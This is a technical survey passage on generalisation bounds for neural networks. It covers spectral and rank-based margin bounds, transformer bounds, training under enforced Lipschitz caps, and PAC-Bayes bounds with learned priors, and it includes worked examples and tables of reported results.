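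Golowich and colleagues also obtained a bound with no explicit dependence on depth or width. It requires the product of the layers' Frobenius norms to stay below some constant and the product of their spectral norms to stay above another. A matrix has equal Frobenius and spectral norms only if its rank is 1. If the two products differ by a factor of 10 in a 100-layer network, then the two norms differ by at most 2.3% in at least one layer, so that layer is close to a rank-1 matrix. Replacing it with such a matrix barely changes the network's outputs. A rank-1 layer passes on a single number, so everything after it is a function of one variable, and a short list of functions can approximate all such functions, however many layers they involve.

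This bound falls only as n^(−1/4), so with 60,000 examples it improves on the √L version only in networks of more than about 245 layers. Golowich and colleagues call its conditions quite restrictive in practice, because the bound grows as 2^L if every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) later gave a bound that requires the Frobenius norm only for the first layer and spectral norms for the rest. But that result starts from linear predictors, for which the number of examples needed for accuracy ε grows exponentially with B²/ε², where B is the cap on the norm.

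Spectral norms alone cannot give a bound independent of width. Golowich and colleagues constructed classes of networks whose complexity grows as the square root of the width even though their spectral norms stay fixed. This is why the spectral margin bound needs a second norm. A PAC-Bayes proof gives a similar bound with Frobenius norms as the second norm, but apart from logarithmic factors it is never smaller than the spectral margin bound.

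It is less clear whether bounds must depend on the product itself. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* gives a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of the class that grows in proportion to the product of spectral norms. Hieu and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, object that such results reflect the scale of the outputs more than the richness of the class, and that they do not settle the case of a bounded loss. An error rate is a bounded loss, so bounds on it may be able to depend more weakly on the product.

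### Choosing the norm after training

Counting parameters avoids the product, because weight norms then enter the bound only through logarithms, but a wide network has a very large number of parameters. Experiments suggest that training tends to produce matrices of approximately low rank, and a square matrix of width w and rank r has about 2wr free parameters instead of w². Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, combine this kind of counting with a norm-based argument.

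They split each matrix at a threshold τ. The singular values above τ form a matrix of low rank, which they cover by counting its parameters. The remaining singular values form a matrix with a small Frobenius norm, which they cover with a norm-based argument. A Schatten index p between 0 and 2 determines the best threshold. Let t be the sum of the pth powers of the singular values, divided by the pth power of the largest. This *soft rank* equals the ordinary rank at p = 0, and for larger p it gives little weight to small singular values. With one p for all layers, inputs of length at most 1 and reference matrices of zero, the leading part of the generalisation gap is of order √((L/n) × the sum of the layers' contributions), and each layer contributes

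(2L·s₁⋯s_L/γ)^(2p/(p+2)) · t^(2/(p+2)) · w^(1 + p/(p+2)),

where w is the layer's number of inputs plus its number of outputs. In the gap itself, the product of spectral norms has the exponent p/(p+2), which is 1/2 at p = 2, 1/3 at p = 1 and 0 at p = 0.

For example, suppose a network has five layers of width 100 and the margin level is 1. In each layer, five singular values equal the spectral norm and the other 95 are one hundredth of that.

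| p | Soft rank | Contribution per layer, spectral norms of 1 | Contribution per layer, spectral norms of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 14.5 | 12,300 | 111,000 |
| 1 | 5.95 | 17,800 | 694,000 |
| 2 | 5.01 | 63,300 | 15.4 million |

If the spectral norms are 1, an index p near 0.5 is best, because it nearly ignores the 95 small singular values for a moderate penalty. If they are 3, their product is 243, which makes every positive index in the table worse than the plain rank, even though the rank counts all 100 singular values in full. The norms aren't known before training, so the theorem uses a union bound over a grid to cover all indices at once, and the user can pick the best p for each layer of the trained network. With 60,000 examples, the best entry in the table still bounds the gap at only about 2.3, before constants and logarithms.

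Older norm-based bounds often improve when the reference matrices are the network's initial weights, but Ledent and colleagues usually get better values with zero matrices, because only then can the soft rank approach the rank of the trained matrix. A second version of their theorem replaces the product of the earlier layers' spectral norms with the largest output of those layers on the training data. For five copies of A and data along (1, −2), this would reduce the factor for the first four layers from 81 to 16.

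Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2025), in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, took another approach to low-rank networks, using a chain rule for a measure related to Rademacher complexity. This keeps rank and width factors from multiplying across layers. Ledent and colleagues point out that the chain rule also adds a constant factor for each layer, which they estimate at 11 or more. Over five layers, these constants multiply to at least 161,000.

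*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, May 2026) extended the choice of index to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer layer uses attention to combine information from different positions in a text, then applies an ordinary feedforward step. The bound has a separate index p for the query–key, value and feedforward matrices of every layer, ranging from p = 0, which gives the rank, to p = 2, which gives the Frobenius norm. The user must still fix caps on the spectral norms in advance. The theorem also covers only a simplified transformer, with one attention head per layer and no residual connections.

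Earlier norm-based bounds for transformers contain a factor C^L, where L is the number of layers and C depends on the spectral norms. Sakai and Imaizumi's bound does not contain this factor when it is stated in terms of rank. If all matrices have the same rank, its leading factor is L·C^L times smaller than that of a 2022 bound by Edelman and colleagues, or about 49,000 times smaller for 12 layers and C = 2. This comparison converts the norms in the older bound into ranks using an inequality that can be loose for a particular trained matrix.

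Sakai and Imaizumi therefore also measured the norms of real weights in the BERT Miniatures, a set of small published language models. They compared only the leading factors of the two bounds, each relative to its value for the smallest model. Their own factor grew more slowly with both depth and width. The best index was 0 for every matrix in every model, so the experiment gives no evidence that intermediate indices help on real transformers. The index was 0 partly because the architecture limits each head's attention matrices to rank 64. For the feedforward matrices, the extra depth and width factors outweighed the benefit of a positive index, as in the last column of the table above. The paper doesn't report a non-vacuous value for any model, and Sakai and Imaizumi expect the full bounds to be vacuous at this scale.

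Hieu and Ledent apply the same idea to individual weights. They count the few large entries in each matrix and use the norm of the many small ones to cover them. The index p now applies to the entries instead of the singular values and runs from 0 to 1. As p approaches 0, the leading term becomes √(L·K/n), where K is the number of non-zero weights in the whole network. Whether this improves on the rank-based bound depends on the matrix. A diagonal matrix of width 1,000 has 1,000 non-zero entries but full rank, so the rank-based bound counts it as around a million parameters. For a rank-1 matrix without zeros, the rank-based bound gives the lower count.

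Hieu and Ledent tested their bounds on networks with three convolutional and five fully connected layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that favours sparse weights. Without logarithmic factors, both their bound and that of Ledent and colleagues were much smaller than a plain parameter count. The best indices also rose when measured layer outputs replaced part of the spectral product, so here the choice after training did depend on the network. But the bounds remain vacuous for large, deep networks. With five layers and 60,000 examples, √(L·K/n) is below 1 only if fewer than 12,000 weights are non-zero, even before constants and logarithms are included, and a single fully connected layer of width 1,000 has a million weights.

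## How large are norm-based bounds in practice, and does constraining the weights help?

Norm-based bounds on ordinary trained networks are still generally vacuous, according to *Bound to Disagree*. Even a vacuous bound can help compare training runs. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* does this in its AlexNet experiments by comparing normalised margins, which are the margins divided by the network's complexity. Larger normalised margins mean a smaller bound.

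Normalised margins separated true from random labels on CIFAR-10, and they mostly ranked other tasks sensibly too. They were much larger on MNIST, where many methods reach a test error of about 1%, than on CIFAR-10. When both datasets had random labels, the margins were slightly smaller on MNIST. But CIFAR-100, which sorts similar images into 100 categories, looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, even though only CIFAR-100 has anything for a network to learn.

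The networks in these comparisons were trained without regularisation. A separate test used several strengths of weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each training step. The normalised margins did not visibly improve, and the paper leaves open how to design a penalty that would improve them.

### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that more data can raise a bound, even though the formulas divide by √n. They trained networks with five layers of width 1,024 on MNIST subsets of different sizes, using a batch size of 1. They stopped each run once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so that runs on different amounts of data were comparable.

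As the number of training examples n increased, the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. Test error fell as n^(−0.43), while the spectral margin bound and a similar PAC-Bayes bound, both without logarithmic factors, grew as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error therefore fell to 37% of its earlier value and the bounds became almost five times larger. Both bounds divide by √n, so the norms in the numerator must have grown as about n^1.18. A bound based on the parameter count does better in this respect, because the number of parameters stays the same as the dataset grows.

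The result depends on the set-up. The table shows how the bounds and test error scaled when Nagarajan and Kolter changed one feature of the set-up.

| Set-up | Growth of the bounds | Bounds with ten times the data | Growth of test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1,024, batch size 1 | n^0.68 | 4.8 times as large | n^(−0.43) |
| Width 128 | n^0.94 | 8.7 times as large | not given |
| Width 2,000 | n^0.79 | 6.2 times as large | not given |
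| Batch size 32 | n^(−0.23) | 0.59 times as large | n^(−0.44) |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^(−0.066) | 0.86 times as large | n^(−0.35) |

With batches of 32, the bounds fell as the number of training examples grew, but only about half as fast as the test error on a logarithmic scale. With the number of examples fixed at 16,384, larger batches lowered the bounds by around two orders of magnitude but slightly raised the test error, so ranking the batch sizes by their bounds gave the wrong order.

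When Nagarajan and Kolter raised the margin level γ to the median margin, the complexity term still grew as n^0.48, because the median margin grew only as n^0.2. This choice also puts half the training examples at or below γ, so the margin loss alone is 50%.

Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that the growth comes from noise in the weight updates, which is greater with small batches. The distance between two runs that started from the same weights and used the same examples in a different order grew as fast as the distance from initialisation. This also limits how much a better reference matrix could help, because if two runs end a distance D apart, any reference matrix fixed beforehand is at least D/2 away from one of them.

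They blame uniform convergence itself for these failures, but leave open whether it could work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

### Why cross-entropy keeps enlarging the weights

Most classifiers, including those in the table, learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes, the loss on an example with margin z is ln(1 + e^(−z)). It is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10, and it never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, doubling the weights in its last layer doubles every margin and lowers the loss. No finite weights therefore minimise the loss, and the norms tend to keep growing until training stops.

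Weight decay keeps the weights from growing indefinitely during training. For plain SGD, it is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights. Suppose every margin equals the size s of the last layer, and the penalty is λs²/2. The sum of loss and penalty is then lowest at s = 5.2 when λ = 0.001, and at s = 7.2 when λ = 0.0001.

Scaling up the weights does not by itself loosen a margin bound, however, because the margins grow along with the norms. It also cannot explain the growth that Nagarajan and Kolter measured, because they stopped every run at the same margin. They repeated the experiment with the squared loss, which penalises differences between the scores and fixed targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Overshooting a target raises this loss, so minimising it does not push the weights to grow without limit. The distance from initialisation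 still grew as n^0.35, and the product of spectral norms grew as about n^0.32 beyond 2,048 examples.

Weight decay can help with this second kind of growth because it favours small norms among networks that fit equally well. Suppose the labels come from a linear rule with weight vector w*. That rule fits a training set of any size, so the smallest norm among linear rules that fit is at most ‖w*‖. If training finds a rule with a norm this small, the numerator of the bound stops growing and the bound falls as 1/√n. Only experiments can show whether real networks behave like this.

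### How close did regularised networks come?

Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, tested it on convolutional networks, in which each unit takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter to every patch. The layer's full matrix contains one copy of the filter per patch, so with 100 patches its Frobenius norm is ten times that of the filter. For three such layers, the product of the matrix norms is 1,000 times the product of the filter norms.

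Their bound adapts the peeling proof of Golowich and colleagues. Because each unit depends on only a few others, each step of the proof uses just the norm of that unit's filter, and the bound contains the product ρ of the filter norms. But the bound also contains the square root of the product of the filter sizes, so each layer of 3 × 3 filters multiplies it by 3. The proof does not rely on shared weights, so it also works if every patch has its own filter.

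To keep ρ small, Galanti and colleagues fixed the norm of every layer except the last, applied weight decay to the last layer and used the squared loss. They trained a five-layer network with about 247,000 parameters to distinguish two classes of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10.

| Training examples | ρ | ρ/√n | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.5 | 4.45 | 0.7% | 18.8% |
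| 5,000 | 68.4 | 0.97 | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| 20,000 | 64.3 | 0.46 | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| 182,394 | 65.0 | 0.15 | 2.9% | 2.6% |

The norm levelled off, whereas it grew in the MNIST experiments of Nagarajan and Kolter. The loss, the batch size, the architecture and the data also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of weight decay. A larger network with about 650,000 parameters behaved similarly, with ρ between 259 and 312. Its ρ/√n at the largest sample size was four times that of the smaller network, although its test error was lower, at 1.9%.

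Galanti and colleagues' bound is larger than ρ/√n, because their theorem multiplies ρ/√n by the filter-size factor, which is 81 for four layers of 3 × 3 filters, and by a depth factor of at least 6.4. If the pixels have a typical length of 1, the bound for the last row of the table is around 80, or 8,000%, although they describe their bounds as "almost non-vacuous".

A later version of the work, *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Sparse Neural Networks*, evaluates the formula with its constants. For networks with three convolutional layers of 2 × 2 filters, trained on MNIST with the squared loss and weight decay, the bound was "surprisingly close to 1" and far below four earlier bounds. It barely changed as the number of channels rose from 200 to 1,000. Stronger weight decay lowered both the bound and the generalisation gap.

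This value covers only the complexity term at a margin level of γ = 1, and the complete bound also adds the margin loss. A network that fits the squared-loss targets exactly has a margin of exactly 1 on every example, which still counts as an error at that level. Weight decay tends to pull the scores below their targets. Counting these examples as correct requires a smaller γ, and halving γ doubles the main part of the complexity term. The complete bound was therefore probably well above 1.

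The bound also grows exponentially with depth. Galanti and colleagues expect it to be loose on harder tasks and call their bounds "not practical in general".

### Fixing the norm before training

Weight decay usually only discourages large weights, so the user still has to measure the norm after training. A stricter method is to choose a cap K on the product of the layers' norms before seeing the data and enforce it throughout training, for instance by rescaling the weight matrices after each step. The fixed-cap theorem then applies directly, so for any chosen margin level γ, the user knows the complexity term before training starts.

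For example, a two-class network might have five layers and a single output whose sign gives the class. Its margin on an example is the output's distance from zero on the correct side. With 60,000 inputs of length 1 and a cap K on the product of Frobenius norms, Golowich and colleagues' bound gives a complexity term of about 0.03·K/γ, plus about 0.02 for 99% confidence. Only the ratio K/γ matters, because a network with twice the product of norms can have twice the margins.

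A small ratio makes the data harder to fit. The network's output can change by at most K·d between two inputs a distance d apart. If the two inputs belong to different classes and both have a margin of at least γ, the output must change by at least 2γ. The network can therefore give both inputs this margin only if d is at least 2γ/K.

| K/γ | Complexity term | Smallest distance at which two inputs from different classes can both have margin γ |
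|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 |

At a ratio of 10, the bound beats random guessing only if fewer than about 18% of the training examples fall short of the margin. The user can't know this fraction before training. The distances between training inputs give a lower limit on it, because at least one input in every pair that is too close must fall short. But the actual fraction also depends on whether any network under the cap fits the data well and whether training finds one. Enforcing the cap moves the uncertainty from the complexity term to the margin loss.

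The user may train under several caps and keep the best result, provided they divide δ among the caps. As with the grid of norms, this loosens the bound only slightly.

### Transformers with an enforced Lipschitz constant

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance modern language models lose under such caps. A network's *Lipschitz constant* is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. The product of spectral norms is an upper limit on this constant for a plain ReLU network, and Newhouse and colleagues derived a similar limit for transformers, measuring distances in units adjusted for each layer's width.

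Their preferred optimiser, Muon, makes weight updates of a known maximum size, which turns weight decay into a strict cap on the spectral norm. If the learning rate is η and the decay parameter is λ, one step changes a spectral norm w to at most (1 − λη)w + η. If w is at most 1/λ, the result is too, so a matrix that starts under this cap never exceeds it. The more common optimiser AdamW does not guarantee this, because it does not control the spectral norm of its updates.

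Newhouse and colleagues also tried more direct methods. Spectral normalisation scales down the whole weight matrix when its largest singular value exceeds a set limit. Their own "soft cap" reduces the singular values near or above the limit and leaves the small ones almost unchanged.

Small networks lose little accuracy when their weights are constrained. A three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare's text reached 60% validation accuracy with a Lipschitz constant below 2. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 15.2 matched the 45% accuracy of a conventionally trained one, whose constant was at most 7,618.8.

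The larger experiment used transformers with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of tokens (words or parts of words) in held-out text that the model predicts correctly.

| Cap on each matrix | Method | Upper limit on the Lipschitz constant | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spectral normalisation | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | Hard cap | 10^105 | 0.7 billion | 34.8% |
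| 8 | Soft cap | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 8 | Spectral normalisation | 10^134 | 0.7 billion | 36.2% |
| 16 | Spectral normalisation | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| None (standard model) | None | No finite limit | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

Matching the standard model took a limit of 10^264 and four times as much training text. If a complexity term is proportional to this limit and falls as 1/√n, bringing it down to 1 at a margin of 1 would require n to be about 10^528 examples. The model with a limit of 10 avoids this problem but gets little more than half as many tokens right as the standard model. Even a limit of 10 would not by itself guarantee a small generalisation gap, since spectral norms alone cannot give a bound independent of width. Newhouse and colleagues do not compute a generalisation bound for any of these models.

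The limit grows so fast because errors can multiply from layer to layer. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to its input, which can double the distance between two inputs even if the layer's own computation never increases it. Newhouse and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average, which keeps the constant from growing with depth as long as the signals inside the network stay small. A cap of 1 ensures this, but none of their models performed well with a cap that tight. With caps of 8 or 16, the guarantee no longer holds and the limit grows rapidly with depth.

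The trained models stayed far from this worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest number inside the model with the limit of 10^264 was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model. A bound based on these measured values could be much smaller than one based on the caps, but computing it would again require the trained network.

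## How does PAC-Bayes bound a network with noisy weights?

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a *noisy network*, which draws new random weights for every prediction. Training sets the distribution of the weights, usually a Gaussian (a bell curve for each weight) centred at or near the weights of an ordinary trained network. The noisy network's population risk and training error are averages over the networks drawn from this distribution.

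The bound needs noise because a network with fixed weights would have an infinite KL divergence from a continuous prior, which gives probability zero to any single setting of the weights. Noise spreads the posterior over a region of similar networks. That region can have positive probability under the prior, so the KL divergence can be finite.

### McAllester's theorem

David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes theorems in 1998 and 1999. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, use the form below, with a confidence term that Andreas Maurer sharpened in 2004. Fix a prior P before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

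population risk of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

KL(Q‖P) is the average, over networks drawn from Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of a network's density under Q to its density under P. If Q is P restricted to a region that holds a fraction p of the prior's probability, the ratio is 1/p throughout the region and the KL divergence is ln(1/p). With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the complexity term is 0.077 for a region with p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The weighted union bound gave 0.076 for a single network with the same share of the prior.

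The proof uses a second, simpler KL divergence, kl(a‖b), between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. For a fixed network, the quantity exp(n·kl(training error‖population risk)) is large only if the training error is a poor estimate of the risk. Maurer showed that the average of this quantity over all possible training sets is at most 2√n.

We then average over networks drawn from the prior as well. The prior is the same for every training set, so the order of the two averages doesn't matter, and the result is still at most 2√n. A non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ (Markov's inequality). With probability at least 1 − δ, the prior average on the actual training set is therefore at most 2√n/δ.

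The next step, the *change of measure*, moves from the prior to the posterior. For any function f of the network,

average of f under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of e^f under P).

To see why, subtract the KL divergence from the left-hand side. What remains is the average under Q of ln(e^f·p/q), where p and q are the two densities. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the average of e^f·p/q under Q is the average of e^f under P. Setting f to n·kl(training error‖population risk) and dividing by n gives

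kl(training error of Q‖population risk of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n,

because kl is convex, so averaging the two error rates first can only lower it. The theorem then follows from the inequality kl(a‖b) ≥ 2(a − b)².

The proof uses the randomness of the training set only to bound an average over the prior, before any posterior Q appears. The change of measure holds for every Q at once, so the user can choose Q after seeing the data. If the prior also depended on the data, the proof could no longer swap the average over the prior with the average over training sets.

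When errors are rare, the kl inequality gives a tighter bound than the square-root form derived from it. The bound is the largest population risk that the kl inequality allows, which the user finds numerically. For one of Dziugaite and Roy's networks, trained on 55,000 examples with a training error of 2.8% and a KL divergence of 5,144, this gives 16.1%, whereas the square-root form gives about 24.5%.

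### Distance divided by noise

Suppose the prior is a Gaussian with its centre at w₀ and standard deviation σ for every weight, and the posterior has the same σ but its centre at the trained weights w. The logarithm of the density ratio at a point v is (‖v − w₀‖² − ‖v − w‖²)/(2σ²). If the network has d weights and v comes from the posterior, ‖v − w‖² averages dσ² and ‖v − w₀‖² averages ‖w − w₀‖² + dσ². The noise cancels, which leaves

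KL = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²).

The number of weights also disappears from the bound, which depends instead on how far the weights have moved from the centre of the prior, measured in units of the noise. The table uses n = 60,000, δ = 0.01 and a distance of 10.

| Noise σ | KL divergence | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,250 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 20,000 | 0.41 |
| 0.02 | 125,000 | 1.02 |
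| 0.01 | 500,000 | 2.04 |

More noise always lowers the complexity term, but too much noise makes the network misclassify training data, which raises the training error that the bound also includes. The bound therefore depends on how much noise the user can add to the weights before this happens, and the user can find that out only by adding noise to the trained network and counting the errors.

A network that tolerates a lot of noise lies in a *flat minimum*, a wide region of weight space where the training error stays low. Before the bounds existed, Hinton and van Camp (1993) and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) argued that such networks generalise well because their weights can be rounded to a few digits without harm, which gives the network a short description. PAC-Bayes turns this argument into a guarantee for the noisy network.

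*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) points out that flatness alone isn't enough, because it depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by 100 and dividing the next by 100 leaves the function unchanged, but the same noise is then 100 times larger relative to the second layer's weights, so the network looks much less tolerant of noise. A usable measure has to combine the noise with the size of the weights, as the KL divergence does.

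The posterior may also use a different amount of noise for each weight, but making the noise much smaller than the prior's increases the KL divergence. A standard deviation one tenth of the prior's adds 1.8 per weight, even if the weight hasn't moved. With 60,000 examples, about 66,000 such weights make the complexity term exceed 1. In a network with a million weights, most must therefore keep roughly as much noise as they had under the prior.

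The prior's σ must not depend on the data, but a grid solves this problem, as it does for norms. Dziugaite and Roy use a grid of prior variances spaced 1% apart. At the variance where their search starts, the grid adds about 12 to a KL divergence in the thousands.

### From two hidden units to two million weights

John Langford and Rich Caruana computed non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks in 2001, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*. Dziugaite and Roy report that these networks had only two hidden units and were trained on several hundred examples. Langford and Caruana trained a network and then varied one weight at a time to find the largest change that raised the training error by no more than about 1%. They multiplied these tolerances by a common factor to set the noise for each weight. The prior was a Gaussian centred at zero, and they chose its width from a grid of values.

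This procedure fails for large networks, where changing any single weight barely affects the errors and so doesn't show how much noise all the weights can tolerate together. Dziugaite and Roy used gradient descent to find the noise instead. They merged the MNIST digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and trained ordinary networks with SGD. They then took another 200,000 steps to lower the PAC-Bayes bound itself, adjusting the centre of the posterior, the noise in each weight and the width of the prior.

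Centring the prior on the network's random initial weights gave much better bounds than centring it on zero. Reordering the hidden units of a layer changes the weights but not the function, so a layer of 600 units has an enormous number of equivalent versions. Training tends to keep the version favoured by the initial weights, while a prior centred on zero has to spread its probability over all of them.

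| Hidden layers | Weights | Training error, noisy | Test error, noisy | KL divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
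| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous (135.2%) |

The bound grows slowly with the size of the network, rising from 16.1% to 22.3% when the number of weights increases fivefold, but the test error doesn't rise with size. When the networks were trained on real labels, the original SGD weights remained well inside the distribution of noisy weights, which supports the view that SGD had found a flat region.

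With random labels, the optimisation had to move the weights a long way, and the KL divergence was still about 40 times larger than with the true labels. The 135.2% is the complexity term alone. In principle, the search could have returned to the prior, where the KL divergence is zero and the noisy network guesses at random, which would have given a bound slightly above 50%.

Nobody can compute the noisy network's training error exactly either, because it is an average over infinitely many networks. Dziugaite and Roy drew 150,000 networks from the posterior, averaged their training errors, and added a small allowance for sampling error. Their bounds hold with probability 96.5% over both the random choice of training data and these draws.

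### Training on the bound

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues minimised a PAC-Bayes bound from the start, without an ordinary training run first. The posterior begins as a copy of the prior. At each step the algorithm draws noisy weights, computes the gradient as usual, and updates both the centre and the noise. The theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1, so they capped the cross-entropy loss and rescaled it. After training, they used the kl inequality to compute a separate bound on the error rate.

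They tested several versions of the training objective. The simplest uses the square-root bound, which is loose when errors are rare. A quadratic version uses the inequality kl(a‖b) ≥ (b − a)²/(2b), which holds when a is less than b. It is tighter than the square-root bound when the population risk b is below 25%. On MNIST, the quadratic version gave the lowest error-rate bounds in almost every setting.

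Training on the bound lowers the bound but also reduces accuracy. The next table is for a convolutional network on the full ten-class MNIST task, with the prior centred at the initial weights. Bayes by Backprop is an earlier method that adds a scaled-down KL term to the training loss.

| Training method | KL divergence per example | Test error, noisy | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic bound | 0.104 | 5.13% | 21.65% |
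| Quadratic bound with a much weaker KL penalty | 0.217 | 3.05% | 28.24% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.395 | 1.54% | 36.45% |

An ordinary network of this design, trained without noise, had a test error of 0.92%. The network with the best guarantee makes more than five times as many mistakes. To approach the ordinary network's accuracy, the posterior has to move far from the prior, which raises the bound. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues observe that the KL term tends to dominate training and often prevents the posterior from moving that far.

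Choosing the training settings by their bounds loosens the final bound very little. Even for a search over 42 million combinations of learning rates, noise levels and other settings, the union bound would have added less than 0.0006 to the right-hand side of the kl inequality.

### Learning the prior from part of the data

A prior centred on the random initial weights is a poor guess at where training will end, and a better guess would lower the KL divergence. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) explains that the user can split the data, train the prior on one part and evaluate the bound on the other. Because the prior doesn't depend on the second part, the proof applies to that part as if it were the whole training set. The posterior can still be trained on all the data.

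Training the prior on half of 60,000 examples halves n in the bound, so the KL divergence has to fall by roughly half to keep the bound from getting worse. It can fall much further. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.1 and a distance of 10 between the initial and final weights, the complexity term was 0.20. If a prior trained on 30,000 examples is at a distance of only 2 from the final weights, the KL divergence drops from 5,000 to 200 and the term falls to 0.06.

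*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) shows that a prior based on part of the training set can give a tighter bound than even the ideal prior chosen with perfect knowledge of the data distribution but without the training set. The difference can decide whether the bound is vacuous. Different training sets lead to different weights, and a prior chosen without the training set must cover all of them. The same problem arose with reference matrices in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments.

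Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured the effect. All rows below use the quadratic objective. "Prior's error" is the test error of the noiseless network at the centre of the prior.

| Task and network | Data used for the prior | Prior's error | Test error, noisy | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | None | 87.92% | 9.21% | 31.55% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 2.02% | 2.02% | 2.79% |
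| MNIST, convolutional | None | 94.78% | 5.13% | 21.65% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 1.04% | 1.04% | 1.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 16.88% | 16.68% | 21.74% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 14.90% | 14.63% | 18.06% |

On MNIST, learning the prior made the bounds 11 to 14 times smaller and improved the networks. Dziugaite and Roy's earlier method, from 2018, trained the prior on the whole training set and used differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can influence the result, to justify reusing the data. For the same fully connected architecture, its best bound was 21%, for a network with a test error of 12%. For a network with a test error of 6%, the bound was 65%.

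The third and fourth columns of the table also show the weakness of learned priors. On MNIST, the final networks are no better than the prior they started from. The bound is tight because the posterior has hardly moved from the prior, and almost all the learning happened while training the prior, which the bound does not cover. When posterior and prior coincide, the KL divergence is zero and the bound amounts to a test of the prior on held-out data. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) makes this objection about harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, where it considers the approach equivalent to an ordinary split into training and test data, but more complex.

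The equivalence isn't quite exact, because the posterior can still learn from the examples that evaluate the bound. On CIFAR-10, with half the data used for the prior, the quadratic objective lowered the test error by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points relative to the prior, depending on the network. A different objective lowered it by 2.1 points on the nine-layer network, but loosened the bound from 30.3% to 37.3%. These are small gains from 25,000 examples. A bound with a random prior accounts for far more of the learning, but is much looser.

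### Removing the noise

The bounds so far do not cover networks with fixed weights, which most people use. Golikov credits Biggs and Guedj (2022) with the first non-vacuous bound that applies directly to the learned model, in their case a network with one hidden layer. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) also treats such networks, trained on MNIST with a smooth S-shaped activation function (erf) in place of ReLU. It bounds the *Jensen gap*, the difference between the average over noisy networks and the value for the network at their centre. To first order, positive and negative noise cancel, so for a smooth function the gap depends on the variance of the noise and how sharply the function curves.

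Neyshabur and colleagues remove the noise with margins instead, and this leads to a norm-based bound. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4 on all possible inputs. Every margin then changes by less than γ/2. If the ordinary network misclassifies an input, the noisy version has a margin below γ/2 there. If the noisy version has a margin below γ/2 on a training example, the ordinary network has a margin below γ. Applying PAC-Bayes to the noisy network at level γ/2 therefore gives a guarantee for the ordinary one:

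population risk ≤ margin loss at level γ + 4√( (KL + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) ).

The proof discards the draws in which the noise is too large, which roughly doubles the KL divergence at most.

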